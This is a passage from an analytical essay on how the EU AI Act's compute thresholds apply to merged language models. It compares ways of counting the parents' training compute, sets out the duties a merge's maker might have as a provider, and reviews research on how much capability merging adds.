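Only merging creates extra routes. Laufer and colleagues point out that a family graph without merges is a tree, in which no model has more than one parent. Each ancestor then has exactly one route to each descendant, so the naive sum and the distinct count are the same for ordinary fine-tunes. That may be why nobody notices that an instruction to add up earlier compute is ambiguous.

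Routes multiply faster under some merging patterns than others. If a hobbyist keeps mixing one new fine-tune into the same model, each generation adds one route, and a merge from the 8-billion-parameter Llama crosses the EU's threshold after 13 generations. With pairwise merging, it crosses the threshold after only four generations.

Double counting at least has a crude logic to it, since more parents could mean more ability. Recursion doesn't even have that, because the naive sum can give different totals for the same file. Take two fine-tunes, A and B. One merge has 30% of A and 70% of B, and another has 60% of A and 40% of B. Their average is

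$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3A + 0.7B) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6A + 0.4B) = 0.45A + 0.55B$$

Anyone could make the same model in a single step, with shares of 45% and 55%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the naive sum is 1.44×10^24 for the single step and 2.88×10^24 for the two-step version. After two more rounds of the same kind of merging, the sum is 1.15×10^25, though the model is still a mixture of A and B. The weights would be identical apart from rounding, so a regulator who had only the weights couldn't tell how the model was made. A hobbyist whose merge exceeded the threshold could get back under it by redoing the merge in fewer steps, at least with plain averages.

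Some published models probably have ancestries like this. Automerger took its parents from a leaderboard top 20 that already contained merges, judging by kosti's data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 7% of downloads to models with two or more rounds of derivation, though that figure includes fine-tuning and every other method.

### When the threshold itself is too low

Counting shared ancestry once removes both of these problems, but it doesn't help when the threshold itself is low. Qwen3-8B, for example, exceeds a 10^24 FLOP threshold on its own. Under the naive sum, a merge of three Qwen3-1.7B fine-tunes, at 3.7×10^23 FLOP each, would also cross that threshold, even though a model that small can run on a phone.

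This gets worse as developers train small models for longer, because a fixed threshold then catches smaller and smaller models, along with merges of them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about as much compute as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Qwen3-8B took more than twice as much. A 10^24 limit is meant to stop nearly all large training, so its designers may accept this. Merges are a side issue for them, since training the parents would already be illegal.

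### Cases near the line

The guidelines let providers use any method of estimating compute, as long as they believe that the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If the reported estimate is E, the true total C can lie anywhere in the range

$$0.7E \le C \le 1.3E$$

For an estimate of exactly 10^25, the allowed range is 7×10^24 to 1.3×10^25. For a merge in that range, two careful people could reach estimates on opposite sides of the threshold and both be within the rules. The naive sum puts six of the eleven merges in the table in this range, including the Chimera and the merge of two 70-billion-parameter fine-tunes. The distinct count puts only the Qwen3 pair there.

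The 30% margin helps providers who honestly can't find out the total, but their estimate must still reflect their best judgement, and they are expected to document their assumptions. A hobbyist who thinks the total is 1.26×10^25 can't report 9.9×10^24 just because the first figure is within 30% of the second. Adding up more parents doesn't make the estimate any better. If the guess for a shared base is 20% too low, every parent's total is about 20% too low, and so is the sum.

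Meta gives only a minimum for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's training tokens ("15T+") and hasn't disclosed its fine-tuning data, but these gaps probably don't matter. The base model would need nearly 24 trillion tokens to cross the threshold by itself, and the naive sum of two fine-tunes is over it in any case.

Mistral 7B is harder to assess because Mistral AI never published how many tokens it trained on. The experiments in *Model Merging* used 27 fine-tunes of it because it was a popular base for merging. A merge of all 27 would cross the EU's line if the base was trained on more than 8.8 trillion tokens. The hobbyist has no way to check, and a guess of five trillion is about as defensible as a guess of ten. Under the distinct count, the unknown number would again not matter, because a single 7-billion-parameter run would need well over 200 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

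### How many public merges would each count catch?

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of merges by base model, so any estimate has to start from a guess. Suppose that out of every 100 public merges, 60 come from older small models such as Mistral 7B and the smaller versions of Llama 2, 30 from bases like Llama 3 8B, and 10 from 70-billion-parameter models of the Llama 3 generation. Mistral 7B's popularity supports the large first share. KaraKaraWitch, in *[Llama 3.3] Model Rock Smashing*, lists several merges at the top size, but each parent's files come to about 140 GB, which must put people off.

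Suppose also that each merge has two parents, neither of which is itself a merge. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the naive sum catches the 10 large merges and the distinct count catches none. At 10^24, the naive sum catches 40 and the distinct count catches 10. At 10^26, neither catches any. The marginal count catches none at any of the three thresholds.

Merges of merges raise the naive figures. If a fifth of the smaller merges had deep enough ancestries, another 18 in every 100 merges would be over the EU's line. A fifth would be a large share, because a Mistral 7B merge might need 30 or more routes back to its base to cross the line, but it is possible because people often merge the leaderboard's top models. On the distinct count, the few merges still over 10^25 would be those with a parent as large as Llama 3 405B or with two large, unrelated bases.

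If there are 10,000 public merges, the naive sum would put roughly 1,000 to 3,000 of them over the EU's threshold, and the distinct count would put perhaps a few dozen over it. The true number of merges could be several times higher or lower, so the naive figure could be a few hundred or more than ten thousand. The gap between the two counts is much more reliable than either count, because it depends on the arithmetic of two 70-billion-parameter fine-tunes rather than on the guessed shares.

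The estimate for 10^24 will also go out of date quickly. If hobbyists move from Llama 3 8B to Qwen3-8B, nearly all of their new merges will exceed that threshold on the distinct count as well.

Someone could do much better than this with existing data. The dataset behind *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) records each model's parents, the type of relationship and the number of downloads, so they could pick out the merges, trace them back to their base models and look up the token counts. The data stop in March 2025, too early to include Qwen3, and depend on what uploaders reported. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent. Merges are probably better documented, since mergekit drafts a model card automatically, but a missing link anywhere in a merge's ancestry can hide a shared base.

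## What would a hobbyist who makes a merge owe under the EU rules?

A hobbyist who merges two downloaded models for fun probably owes nothing under the AI Act, however much compute went into the parents. The Act's duties apply to providers. A hobbyist becomes a provider only by supplying the merge as part of a commercial activity and, on the Commission's reading, only if merging changed the model significantly. Neither condition is as clear as it should be for merges. A hobbyist who meets both with a merge above the systemic-risk threshold would have nearly all the duties of a large AI company.

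### Is uploading a merge a commercial activity?

Someone who makes a merge and only chats with it at home has no provider duties, because they haven't supplied it to anyone. But the European Commission gives uploading a model to a public hub for download as an example of placing it on the market. It also treats the person who developed and uploaded the model as the provider, so Hugging Face doesn't have provider duties for the merges it hosts. The rules apply even if the maker lives outside the EU and charges nothing.

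However, the Act counts a supply only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission refers to the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, for the meaning of that phrase. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's blog, quotes the Blue Guide as saying that whether a supply is commercial depends on things like its regularity and the supplier's intentions, and that "occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists" in principle don't count as commercial. The Hugging Face guide also points to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, which doesn't treat free software as commercial if its makers don't monetise it. The Hugging Face guide concludes that the AI Act is unlikely to cover individual hobbyists, but calls the exact boundary an open question.

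The word "occasional" could count against people who upload merges every week, but a regular hobby isn't a business, and money probably matters more than frequency. A hobbyist who put a merge behind a paid subscription would be much easier to call commercial. So would a consulting company that gives a merge away, since the release advertises its services. A company can be covered without publishing anything, because the Commission also counts models used in internal processes that are essential to a service for others.

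The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. That should cover merges academics make for an experiment, but it less clearly covers a merge someone posts for other people to chat with.

### Does merging make someone a provider?

If the upload is commercial, the next question is whether its maker is a provider or just somebody who modified a provider's model. The Commission accepts that most modifications shouldn't turn people into providers. A modifier becomes one only if the change to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. As an indication, the Commission compares the compute used for the modification with the original model's training compute:

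$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

This works well enough for fine-tuning. A fine-tune usually takes about 1% of the original's compute, so its maker is far below one third. For a merge, it isn't clear what to put on the left side. Take two fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and treat the first as the original:

| What counts as the modification | Share of the original's compute | Does it pass one third? |
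|---|---|---|
| Only the arithmetic of the merge | about 10^-14 | no |
| The merge and the second parent's fine-tuning | about 1% | no |
| The second parent's full history | about 100% | yes |

If only new compute counts, no ordinary merge comes close to the one-third threshold, and the hobbyist owes nothing. If the second parent's full training history counts, almost every merge of equal parents exceeds the threshold. If the shared base counts only once, as part of the original model (middle row), a hobbyist would need to merge about 35 fine-tunes of one base to exceed it.

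If the parents differ in size, whether the merge exceeds the threshold can also depend on which one is treated as the original. Fan and colleagues mixed a cut-down Qwen2.5-32B into Qwen2.5-3B. Counting each parent's full training history, the larger one took about eleven times as much compute as the smaller one, so the merge easily exceeds the threshold if the 3B model is the original. If the 32B model is the original, the other parent adds only 9% and the merge stays below the threshold. The 3B model is the more natural choice, since the merged model has its size and at least 95% of its weights, but the Commission has no rule for choosing.

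The new-compute reading is probably right below the systemic-risk line. The Commission writes of compute "used for the modification", and someone who downloads a second model hasn't used the compute that trained it. The Commission also assumes, in explaining the threshold, that modifying a model means training it on more data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. A reading that caught nearly every merge would contradict this. It could also greatly increase the number of regulated models, since hobbyists have made thousands of merges. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified 201 models above the Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold, with another 126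 possibly above it.

Paragraph 121, the rule for adding up parents' compute, is useful for counting a model's compute but is a poor guide to who the provider is. It does offer the best textual argument for treating the hobbyist as a provider, because it describes a merge as a model "created by combining model weights", which sounds more like developing a new model than modifying an old one. A person who develops a model and places it on the market is its provider, regardless of the one-third test. But the same paragraph also covers models that start their training from existing weights, as every fine-tune does. If that made someone a developer, the rule for modifiers would apply to almost nothing.

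There is a stronger case for counting the second parent's training compute when a parent is already above the systemic-risk threshold. For those models, the Commission defines training compute as the cumulative total, which includes the compute used to train a merge's parents. A hobbyist merging fine-tunes of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 therefore has less reason to assume they owe nothing than one merging 8-billion-parameter models.

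The Commission has a fallback for modifiers who don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. They compare the compute used for their modification with a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3×10^22 FLOP for an ordinary model and 3.3×10^24 for one with systemic risk. This helps with a base like Mistral 7B, whose token count is undisclosed, but only if just the new compute counts. If the second parent's training compute also counted, a 7-billion-parameter parent trained on about 0.8 trillion tokens would be enough to exceed the lower limit.

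### One third isn't the whole test

A hobbyist with a low compute figure may still have obligations, because the legal test is whether the change to the model is significant, and the compute comparison is only an indication of that. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls the one-third figure a rule of thumb. Lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge have seen fine-tuning with fairly small datasets materially change a model's capabilities, so they advise looking at the change itself as well.

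Most community merges should pass this closer look, because Hitit and colleagues measured only tiny average gains. Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics merge is a harder case, because it did about twice as well as its best parent. The legal test is about how much a model changes, so it doesn't help that both models were small. One can argue that better scores on one kind of problem aren't a significant change in a general-purpose model. The Commission hasn't said how much improvement is enough.

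Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, finds two other gaps. The Commission doesn't say whether several small modifications add up, which matters for people who merge merges, at least if the parents' compute counts. It also doesn't say who is responsible for a modified model when the modifier isn't a provider. Orrick infers that the original provider is responsible, but a merge has several original providers, who usually don't know it exists.

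Orrick also suggests an exception, based on the Blue Guide, for a modifier who releases the model under their own name or trademark. Hobbyists nearly always give their merges new names, so this exception could make most of them responsible if their uploads were commercial. But it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider only through a significant change, and the AI Office seems unlikely to use the exception against a hobbyist.

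Neither the FAQ, which covers modifying and fine-tuning, nor Orrick's analysis mentions merges. The Commission covers merging by a model's own provider, but doesn't explain when anyone else's merge makes them a provider. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, finds that even after the guidelines it remains uncertain when a modifier becomes a provider in practice. A one-line example about merges would help more people than most of the existing examples in the guidance do.

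### Modifications that lift a model over the line

In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office used fixed amounts of compute instead of a share of the original model's compute. A modifier would presumably become a provider after using about 3×10^21 FLOP, a third of the draft's threshold for general-purpose models. Someone who modified a model already above 10^25 FLOP would become the provider of a model with systemic risk after using about 3×10^24 FLOP. If the original was below 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office would add its compute to the modification's, and the modifier would become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the total passed 10^25 FLOP.

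The final guidelines have no such clause for original models below the 10^25 threshold. Their section on systemic risk covers only modifications of models that already pose that risk. But the ordinary rules have nearly the same effect. A modifier who passes the one-third threshold is a provider, and the modified model's cumulative compute includes the original's, so the modified model is presumed to pose systemic risk if the total exceeds 10^25.

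There is a gap when a modification crosses the line without passing one third. Writing C for the original's compute and m for the modification's, this requires

$$C + m > 10^{25} \quad\text{and}\quad m \le \tfrac{C}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C > 7.5 \times 10^{24}$$

For example, a developer might take a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP and train it for another 2×10^24. The total is 1.1×10^25, but the added training is only 22% of the original compute. The draft rule would have covered this developer, but the final text doesn't unless the change is significant for some other reason or the Commission designates the model, which it can do whether the model is above or below the threshold.

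The readings differ much more for merges. The naive sum of the training compute for two 70-billion-parameter fine-tunes is above the systemic-risk threshold. If the second parent's full training history counts as the modification, the modification passes the one-third threshold and the hobbyist becomes the provider of a model with presumed systemic risk. If only new compute counts, the sum is still above the systemic-risk threshold, but the hobbyist isn't a provider, so nobody has to notify the Commission about the merge.

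### What a provider owes

Suppose that a hobbyist does count as a provider. The duties depend on whether the model is above the line and, below it, on the licence:

| Duty | Below the line, open licence | Below the line, restricted licence | Above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | no | yes | yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | no | yes | yes |
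| An EU representative, if the maker is outside the EU | no | yes | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of the training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Notifying the Commission | no | no | yes |
| Evaluating the model and reducing systemic risks | no | no | yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | no | no | yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | no | no | yes |

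The open-source exemptions in the first column have three main conditions. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The maker must publish the weights and enough information about the architecture and how to use the model. The maker also can't monetise the model, for instance by charging for access or requiring users to provide personal data. Uploading to an open repository isn't monetisation in itself, and optional paid support is allowed.

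Many merges would not qualify for the exemption because of their licence. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require such permission above 700 million monthly users, and the guide on Hugging Face's blog lists Llama 3 8B among the models that aren't exempt. A hobbyist can't normally remove a parent's restrictions by merging it with another model, so a merge with one Llama parent can lose the exemption even if the other parent is fully open. An American who released such a merge commercially, and who counted as a provider, would have to appoint a representative in the EU.

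Some merges would also fail because their makers publish too little information about them. The Commission wants that information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to run it. An automatically generated model card of about one kilobyte, like the one for mergekit-slerp-eundxnq, may not include all of that, though writing the rest should take an evening at most.

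The two duties that open licences don't remove, a copyright policy and a training summary, may be easier for a hobbyist to meet than they sound. A modifier's policy and summary only have to cover the data used in the modification. A plain average uses no data, so the summary would be nearly empty. But if the hobbyist counts as a provider because of the second parent's training, the summary should logically cover that parent's training data. The hobbyist doesn't have this information and could at best link to the parent's own summary, if its provider has published one.

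Providers of models, including merges, placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain a model or supply information about its data that is no longer available.

### Above the line

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. In the notification, the provider must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. The provider must then test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it do harm (adversarial testing), and keep assessing and mitigating its systemic risks for as long as the model exists.

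An individual would struggle to meet these duties. TNG Technology Consulting runs its Chimera merge on servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips, according to a user's copy of the model card, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-TNG-R1T2-Chimera*. A hobbyist can merge models of that size slowly on a cheap computer but can't test them thoroughly on one. Some of the duties also make little sense for a published merge. A hobbyist can't easily protect a file from theft when anyone can download it, or withdraw a risky version after others have copied it.

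The provider can argue that the model doesn't belong in this class. The presumption is that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider can submit benchmark results and other evidence with the notification, and bears the burden of proof. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this procedure a key contribution of the final guidelines, since the draft didn't set it out.

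A typical community merge should have a good case. The standard rises as the best models improve, and an average of two 2024 models is well behind the leaders in 2026. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, and 1.26×10^25 isn't far above it. But the argument has to be about what the model can do, so safeguards the provider has added or plans to add don't count.

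Presenting arguments to the Commission does not suspend the duties. They apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, and if the Commission accepts the arguments, they end only when it tells the provider. A hobbyist with a harmless merge would therefore owe the full set of duties while waiting for an answer, and would have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially. For someone with no staff, the simplest response is to delete the upload.

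Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hobbyist with no turnover, the maximum is €15 million. The Commission has to consider the circumstances of each case, so a fine near that amount against an individual seems very unlikely. As Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains, the AI Office can also ask for documents, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps. The Commission can also recall a model from the market.

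### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to companies on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One was about safety, security and independent evaluations, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 AI companies that had neither published training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

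The second set matters more for merges, because models on Hugging Face commonly lack training summaries, and thousands of those without one are merges. The AI Office wrote to a few dozen companies, so it evidently wasn't looking for hobbyists. There seems to be no public case against anyone for a merged model, but after only a few months of enforcement, that is weak evidence of what the AI Office would do later.

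### TNG's advice to its European users

At least one maker of a merge reacted to the Act. TNG, a German consulting company, put an "EU AI Act" notice on the model card of its three-parent Chimera. TNG cited "the strict new guidelines" taking effect on 2 August 2025 and recommended that users in the EU either assess their own compliance or stop using the model after 1 August. The notice also covered TNG's earlier two-parent Chimera.

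The dates don't support the impression that a compute rule drove this merge out of Europe. A copy of the card by TNG Technology Consulting (2025), stored on 6 July 2025, already had the notice. The Commission didn't publish its final guidelines, the first to mention weight merging, until 18 July. TNG may have read the April draft, with its rule for combined models, or may have been nervous about a new law. The notice doesn't mention compute, merging or the systemic-risk line. The company had also become more cautious over a few months. The card for its first model, TNG Technology Consulting's *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025), has no EU notice between the section on use and risks and the contact details.

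TNG also addressed the notice to the wrong people, because the duties for general-purpose models fall on providers, and a European who downloads the Chimera to chat with it isn't one. TNG was more likely the provider, because it is a company that published the model under its own name. A firm can keep a model off the EU market by clearly and unequivocally excluding its distribution and use there, but TNG only recommended that users check the rules or stop using the model.

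TNG doesn't seem to have given up on the model either. On 1 August, the last day for unassessed use in Europe under the notice's advice, it updated the Chimera to support function calling, which lets a model use outside tools. TNG still offers the weights on its Hugging Face page under the permissive MIT licence, and users have kept posting questions there. Nobody has published figures on how many Europeans stopped using it.

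TNG's notice is decent evidence that the Act worried one company enough to warn its users. It doesn't show much about whether the rules deterred anyone from merging, because TNG had already made and released the model and kept it online. Deterrence would be harder to see, since a hobbyist who decides not to upload a merge leaves no notice. Mergekit's custom licence put off even people it didn't restrict, and working out whether a licence applies is much easier than working out whether a second parent counts toward the one-third threshold.

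## Does a merge gain capability in proportion to its parents' compute?

A merge of community fine-tunes gains far less capability than the naive sum of its parents' compute suggests. The parents share nearly all of their training, so each extra parent adds a few skills, while the naive sum counts the base model's entire compute again. When a developer plans to split training and merge the results, each piece contains substantial training that the others lack, so distinct compute is a fair guide to the merged model's capability, although some designs do better than it predicts.

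### What does another parent add?

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested how the gains from merging change with the number and size of the parents. They took seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each for nine fields: five branches of mathematics, three sciences and code. Then they merged groups of one to nine fine-tunes by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, which gave 10,866 merged models. They measured each merged model's loss (prediction error) on text kept out of training.

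For a base model with N parameters and k parents, the average loss closely followed this formula:

$$\text{loss}(N,k) = L_\infty(N) + \frac{A(N)}{k+b}$$

The first term is a floor that depends on the size of the base model. Extra parents can reduce the second term, in which b is a small constant. If b is zero, one parent leaves the loss A above the floor. The second parent lowers that gap to A/2, while the ninth lowers it from A/8 to A/9, a drop of only A/72. In the measurements, five parents gave 85% of the improvement between one and nine, and six gave 90%. Going from six parents to nine raises the naive sum by half but brings only the last tenth of the improvement.

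A model with one weight is enough to see where the floor comes from. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the weight by an amount that varies between fine-tunes, with mean μ and variance σ². Near the base model, the loss is roughly a curve with slope g and curvature h. Averaging k fine-tunes leaves the mean change at μ but cuts its variance to σ²/k, so the expected loss is

$$\underbrace{L_0 + g\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}h\mu^2}_{\text{floor}} \; + \; \frac{h\sigma^2}{2k}$$

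where L₀ is the loss of the base model. Extra parents from the same pool only remove the scatter around the mean change, and once the scatter is gone they have nothing left to remove. The naive sum has no such limit.

The size of the base model mattered much more than the number of parents. With nine parents, the average loss was 0.739 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.430 for the 32-billion-parameter model, which took about 64 times as much compute to pretrain. A merge of 576 fine-tunes of the small model would have about the same naive sum as the merge of nine large ones. If the formula holds that far, which nobody has tested, going from nine small parents to 576 would reduce the loss by only about an eighth as much as going from one to nine did. Distinct compute at least ranks the two merges correctly. Wang and colleagues also found that the part of the loss extra parents can remove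 stays flat or shrinks as the base model grows, so extra parents probably help least in the large models that are near a threshold.

The researchers trained these parents with one recipe to cover different fields, which is closer to a hobbyist's best case than to a typical merge. Hitit and colleagues merged random public fine-tunes and measured average gains below 1%. Loss also isn't the same as capability, and extra parents look even less useful on benchmarks. In tests on two Llama models, scores rose quickly up to about three parents and then levelled off.

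The parents in this experiment were fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than most of those being trained. Some of what the parents learned therefore came from R1's training, which neither the naive sum nor distinct compute includes.

### The Chimera experiments

Klagges and colleagues studied a much larger merge, their 671-billion-parameter Chimera. Its parents were V3-0324, a chat model that answers concisely, and R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers.

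The program compared the parents one tensor at a time. It calculated the typical (root-mean-square) difference between corresponding weights and merged the two tensors only if this exceeded a threshold δ:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = \begin{cases} (1-\lambda)\,W_{\text{V3-0324}} + \lambda\,W_{\text{R1}} & \text{if the difference is above } \delta \\ W_{\text{V3-0324}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here λ is R1's share. The researchers varied λ and δ, and merged either all the tensors or only the routed experts. They rated each result by its average score on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and MT-Bench (open-ended conversation). Every merge they tried produced a working model.

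Reasoning ability mostly rose smoothly as R1's share increased, but the style of the answers changed abruptly. The merged models usually marked the end of their reasoning the way R1 does when R1's share was at least 0.504, but usually not below that. Answer length also jumped near an equal mix. Two merges with the same parents, the same naive sum and almost the same weights can therefore behave quite differently.

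The threshold experiments helped show which parts of the model hold R1's ability. With equal shares and the threshold δ at about 1.5 on the researchers' scale, the program merged most of the routed experts and most of the attention tensors, which relate the words of a text to one another. At 2.5 it left out most of the shared experts, which process every token. Above that it also left out attention and merged only the routed experts that differed most. Scores stayed stable up to a threshold of about 3, then fell as the merge kept less of R1's routed experts. Answers got steadily shorter as the threshold rose.

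This suggested that R1's routed experts held most of its reasoning ability and that V3-0324 could supply everything else, so the researchers built the released Chimera from those parts. It performs at about R1's level and uses about 40% fewer output tokens, which makes it nearly as fast as V3-0324. The researchers also found it competitive on BigCodeBench, a programming test.

The naive sum for this merge is twice the figure for R1, but the merge is only about as capable as R1. It is more efficient, producing about 1.7 times as many answers for the same running budget. Users evidently valued this, since one platform was processing nearly 5 billion tokens a day with the Chimera in late May 2025. A user could use the savings to make more attempts at a hard problem, so the efficiency gain has some bearing on capability, but it is far less than a developer would expect from doubling the training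 compute.

Some merges beat both parents. Klagges and colleagues cite a TIES merge of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics and code models that outperformed both on reasoning tests, and Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics merge did about twice as well as its best parent. These merges combined skills that the tests required together. Doubling a model's pretraining should improve it on a broader range of tasks, so a large gain on a well-chosen task doesn't justify counting the base model twice.

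### Branch-Train-Merge and its successors

Some researchers split training on purpose because training one model on thousands of chips requires constant communication between the chips. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, first trained a "seed" model on mixed text. They made eight copies and trained each on one kind of text, such as court opinions. They then combined these experts either by averaging their weights or by using an ensemble, which keeps the experts separate and averages their predictions.

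The table shows results for models of 1.3 billion parameters, all trained for the same number of updates. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity on the eight kinds of text |
|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 14.2 |
| Equal average of the eight experts | 18.0 |
| The best single expert for each kind of text | 13.8 |
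| Average with shares fitted to each kind of text | 13.4 |
| Ensemble | 13.0 |

The equal average was clearly worse than the model trained on everything. The fitted average was better, but each parent's share changed with the text, so it was in effect a set of different merges. The ensemble was better still, but it had 10.4 billion parameters in total and took more compute to run.

Averaging also needed a long shared start. Without the seed phase, it gave perplexities in the thousands, even though the experts started from the same random weights. It worked best when the seed phase took about 60–70% of the compute, and this limits how much a developer can gain by splitting a run. Suppose that each piece must stay below a threshold T, that the seed takes a share q of the total compute C, and that n pieces divide the rest equally. Then

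$$qC + \frac{(1-q)\,C}{n} < T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C < \frac{T}{q + (1-q)/n}$$

If the seed takes 60% of the total compute, splitting the rest between two pieces allows a total of 1.25 times the threshold, and using more pieces can't raise that above 1.67 times. The experiments used small models, and the best share for the seed seemed to fall as the models grew. If the share were 40%, the limit would be 2.5 times the threshold.

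Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) scaled the idea up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in *Branch-Train-MiX*. They trained one copy on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, another on 210 billion of code and a third on 42 billion of Wikipedia. Then they combined these copies and the original into a mixture-of-experts model, averaging the layers that weren't experts, and trained the whole model on another 80 billion tokens. Its average benchmark score was 47.9, compared with 40.7 for the original Llama 2.

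The fairest comparison is a mixture-of-experts model that the researchers trained as a single model from the start. It scored 47.3 and took 1,007 GPU-days (days of work by one chip), while the merged version took 926. This looks like a small win for splitting, but GPU-days and FLOP don't measure the same thing. The merged version trained on 533 billion tokens and the joint version on 252 billion. With 6.7 billion active parameters during the separate training and 11.1 billion in the mixture, the totals after the original Llama 2 are:

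$$\begin{aligned}
\text{merged:}\quad & 6 \times \big(6.7 \times 453 + 11.1 \times 80\big) \times 10^{18} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{22} \\
\text{joint:}\quad & 6 \times 11.1 \times 252 \times 10^{18} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{22}
\end{aligned}$$

The merged version took about 40% more operations to reach nearly the same score. Splitting the training used the chips more efficiently, but a regulator who counts FLOP would see no advantage in it.

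Cohere used planned merging in a commercial model, Command A, in 2025. It trained separate experts for different skills from one base model and merged their weights. Cohere split only the training after pretraining, so in terms of compute Command A resembles a well-organised community merge more than a divided pretraining run.

### FlexOlmo

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) set out to let organisations build a model together without sharing their data. They pretrained a 7-billion-parameter public model on 1 trillion tokens. Each data owner then trained an expert on 50 billion tokens of their own, and the experts became parts of one mixture-of-experts model.

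Each owner starts with a small mixture that contains two copies of the public model's expert layers. The owner freezes one copy, along with the rest of the public model, and trains the other as the new expert. Every new expert is therefore trained alongside the same frozen copy, which helps it work with experts it wasn't trained with. Each owner also trains a small part of the router, and joining these parts gives the full router.

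In a test with general web text and three specialised datasets (mathematics, code and educational text), the average scores were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 42.5 |
| Equal average of the weights | 39.6 |
| Weighted average of the weights | 42.2 |
| Branch-Train-Merge ensemble | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training with the same compute | 46.3 |
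| Joint training with twice the compute | 51.5 |

Ordinary averaging recovered little of what the experts had learned. The equal average gained 2.7 points over the public model, compared with 9.4 for joint training, and did worse than the mathematics expert alone. Without the training that teaches experts to work together, FlexOlmo's own score was much lower, at 38.8.

With that preparation, FlexOlmo beat joint training at equal compute by 1.5 points, while doubling the compute for joint training added 5.2 points. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, FlexOlmo matched joint training that used about 1.2 times as much compute. This estimate is rough because the test used 100 questions per subtask, so some of the gap may be noise. It also counts only the compute spent after training the public model. If the public model's pretraining is included, the difference is a few percent of the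 total.

The results also show that compute is only loosely related to individual skills. The public model scored 8.1 on the mathematics tests, and the mathematics expert scored 50.4 after training on only 5% as many tokens. Most of that improvement came from the choice of data, and it occurred before any merging.

### Merging two memories

Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, found a case where merging lost a great deal of capability. They train a small language model to serve as a memory for a collection of documents, and a larger model then queries it. When new documents arrive, the developer can retrain the memory model on all the documents, or train a second one on the new documents and merge the two.

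The researchers tested this on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long texts such as books and film scripts. They split the material in half, wrote about 640,000 question-and-answer pairs for each half, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on each. The best of 14 ways to merge the copies was a version of TIES. When one larger model asked the questions, the merged memory answered 15.8% correctly and the fully retrained one 26.9%. When Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, asked them, the figures were 34.5% and 53.6%. In both cases, the merged memory gave over a third fewer correct answers than the retrained one.

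Merging took about 48 hours on eight H100 chips and retraining took 72, but 24 of those 72 hours went to a first memory model that the developer discards when the second half of the data arrives. Training once on both halves takes 48 hours, the same as training two models to merge. A developer trying to evade a threshold would have all the data from the start, so merging would save no training time and produce a much worse model.

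Quek and colleagues argue that the merged memory still beat every system that looks up passages in the documents. That is true with Gemini, but with the weaker questioner two of those systems scored about 21%, well above the merge.

The loss was probably large partly because the two halves contained different facts. Two fine-tunes for different branches of mathematics probably make some of the same useful changes, and averaging keeps those. Facts about one novel don't help with another, so averaging mainly weakens each model's recall. Both models were fine-tuned from the same base, so this isn't direct evidence about dividing pretraining. Their fine-tuning took less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the base, yet the naive sum would count the base's pretraining twice.

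### Why the two kinds of merge differ

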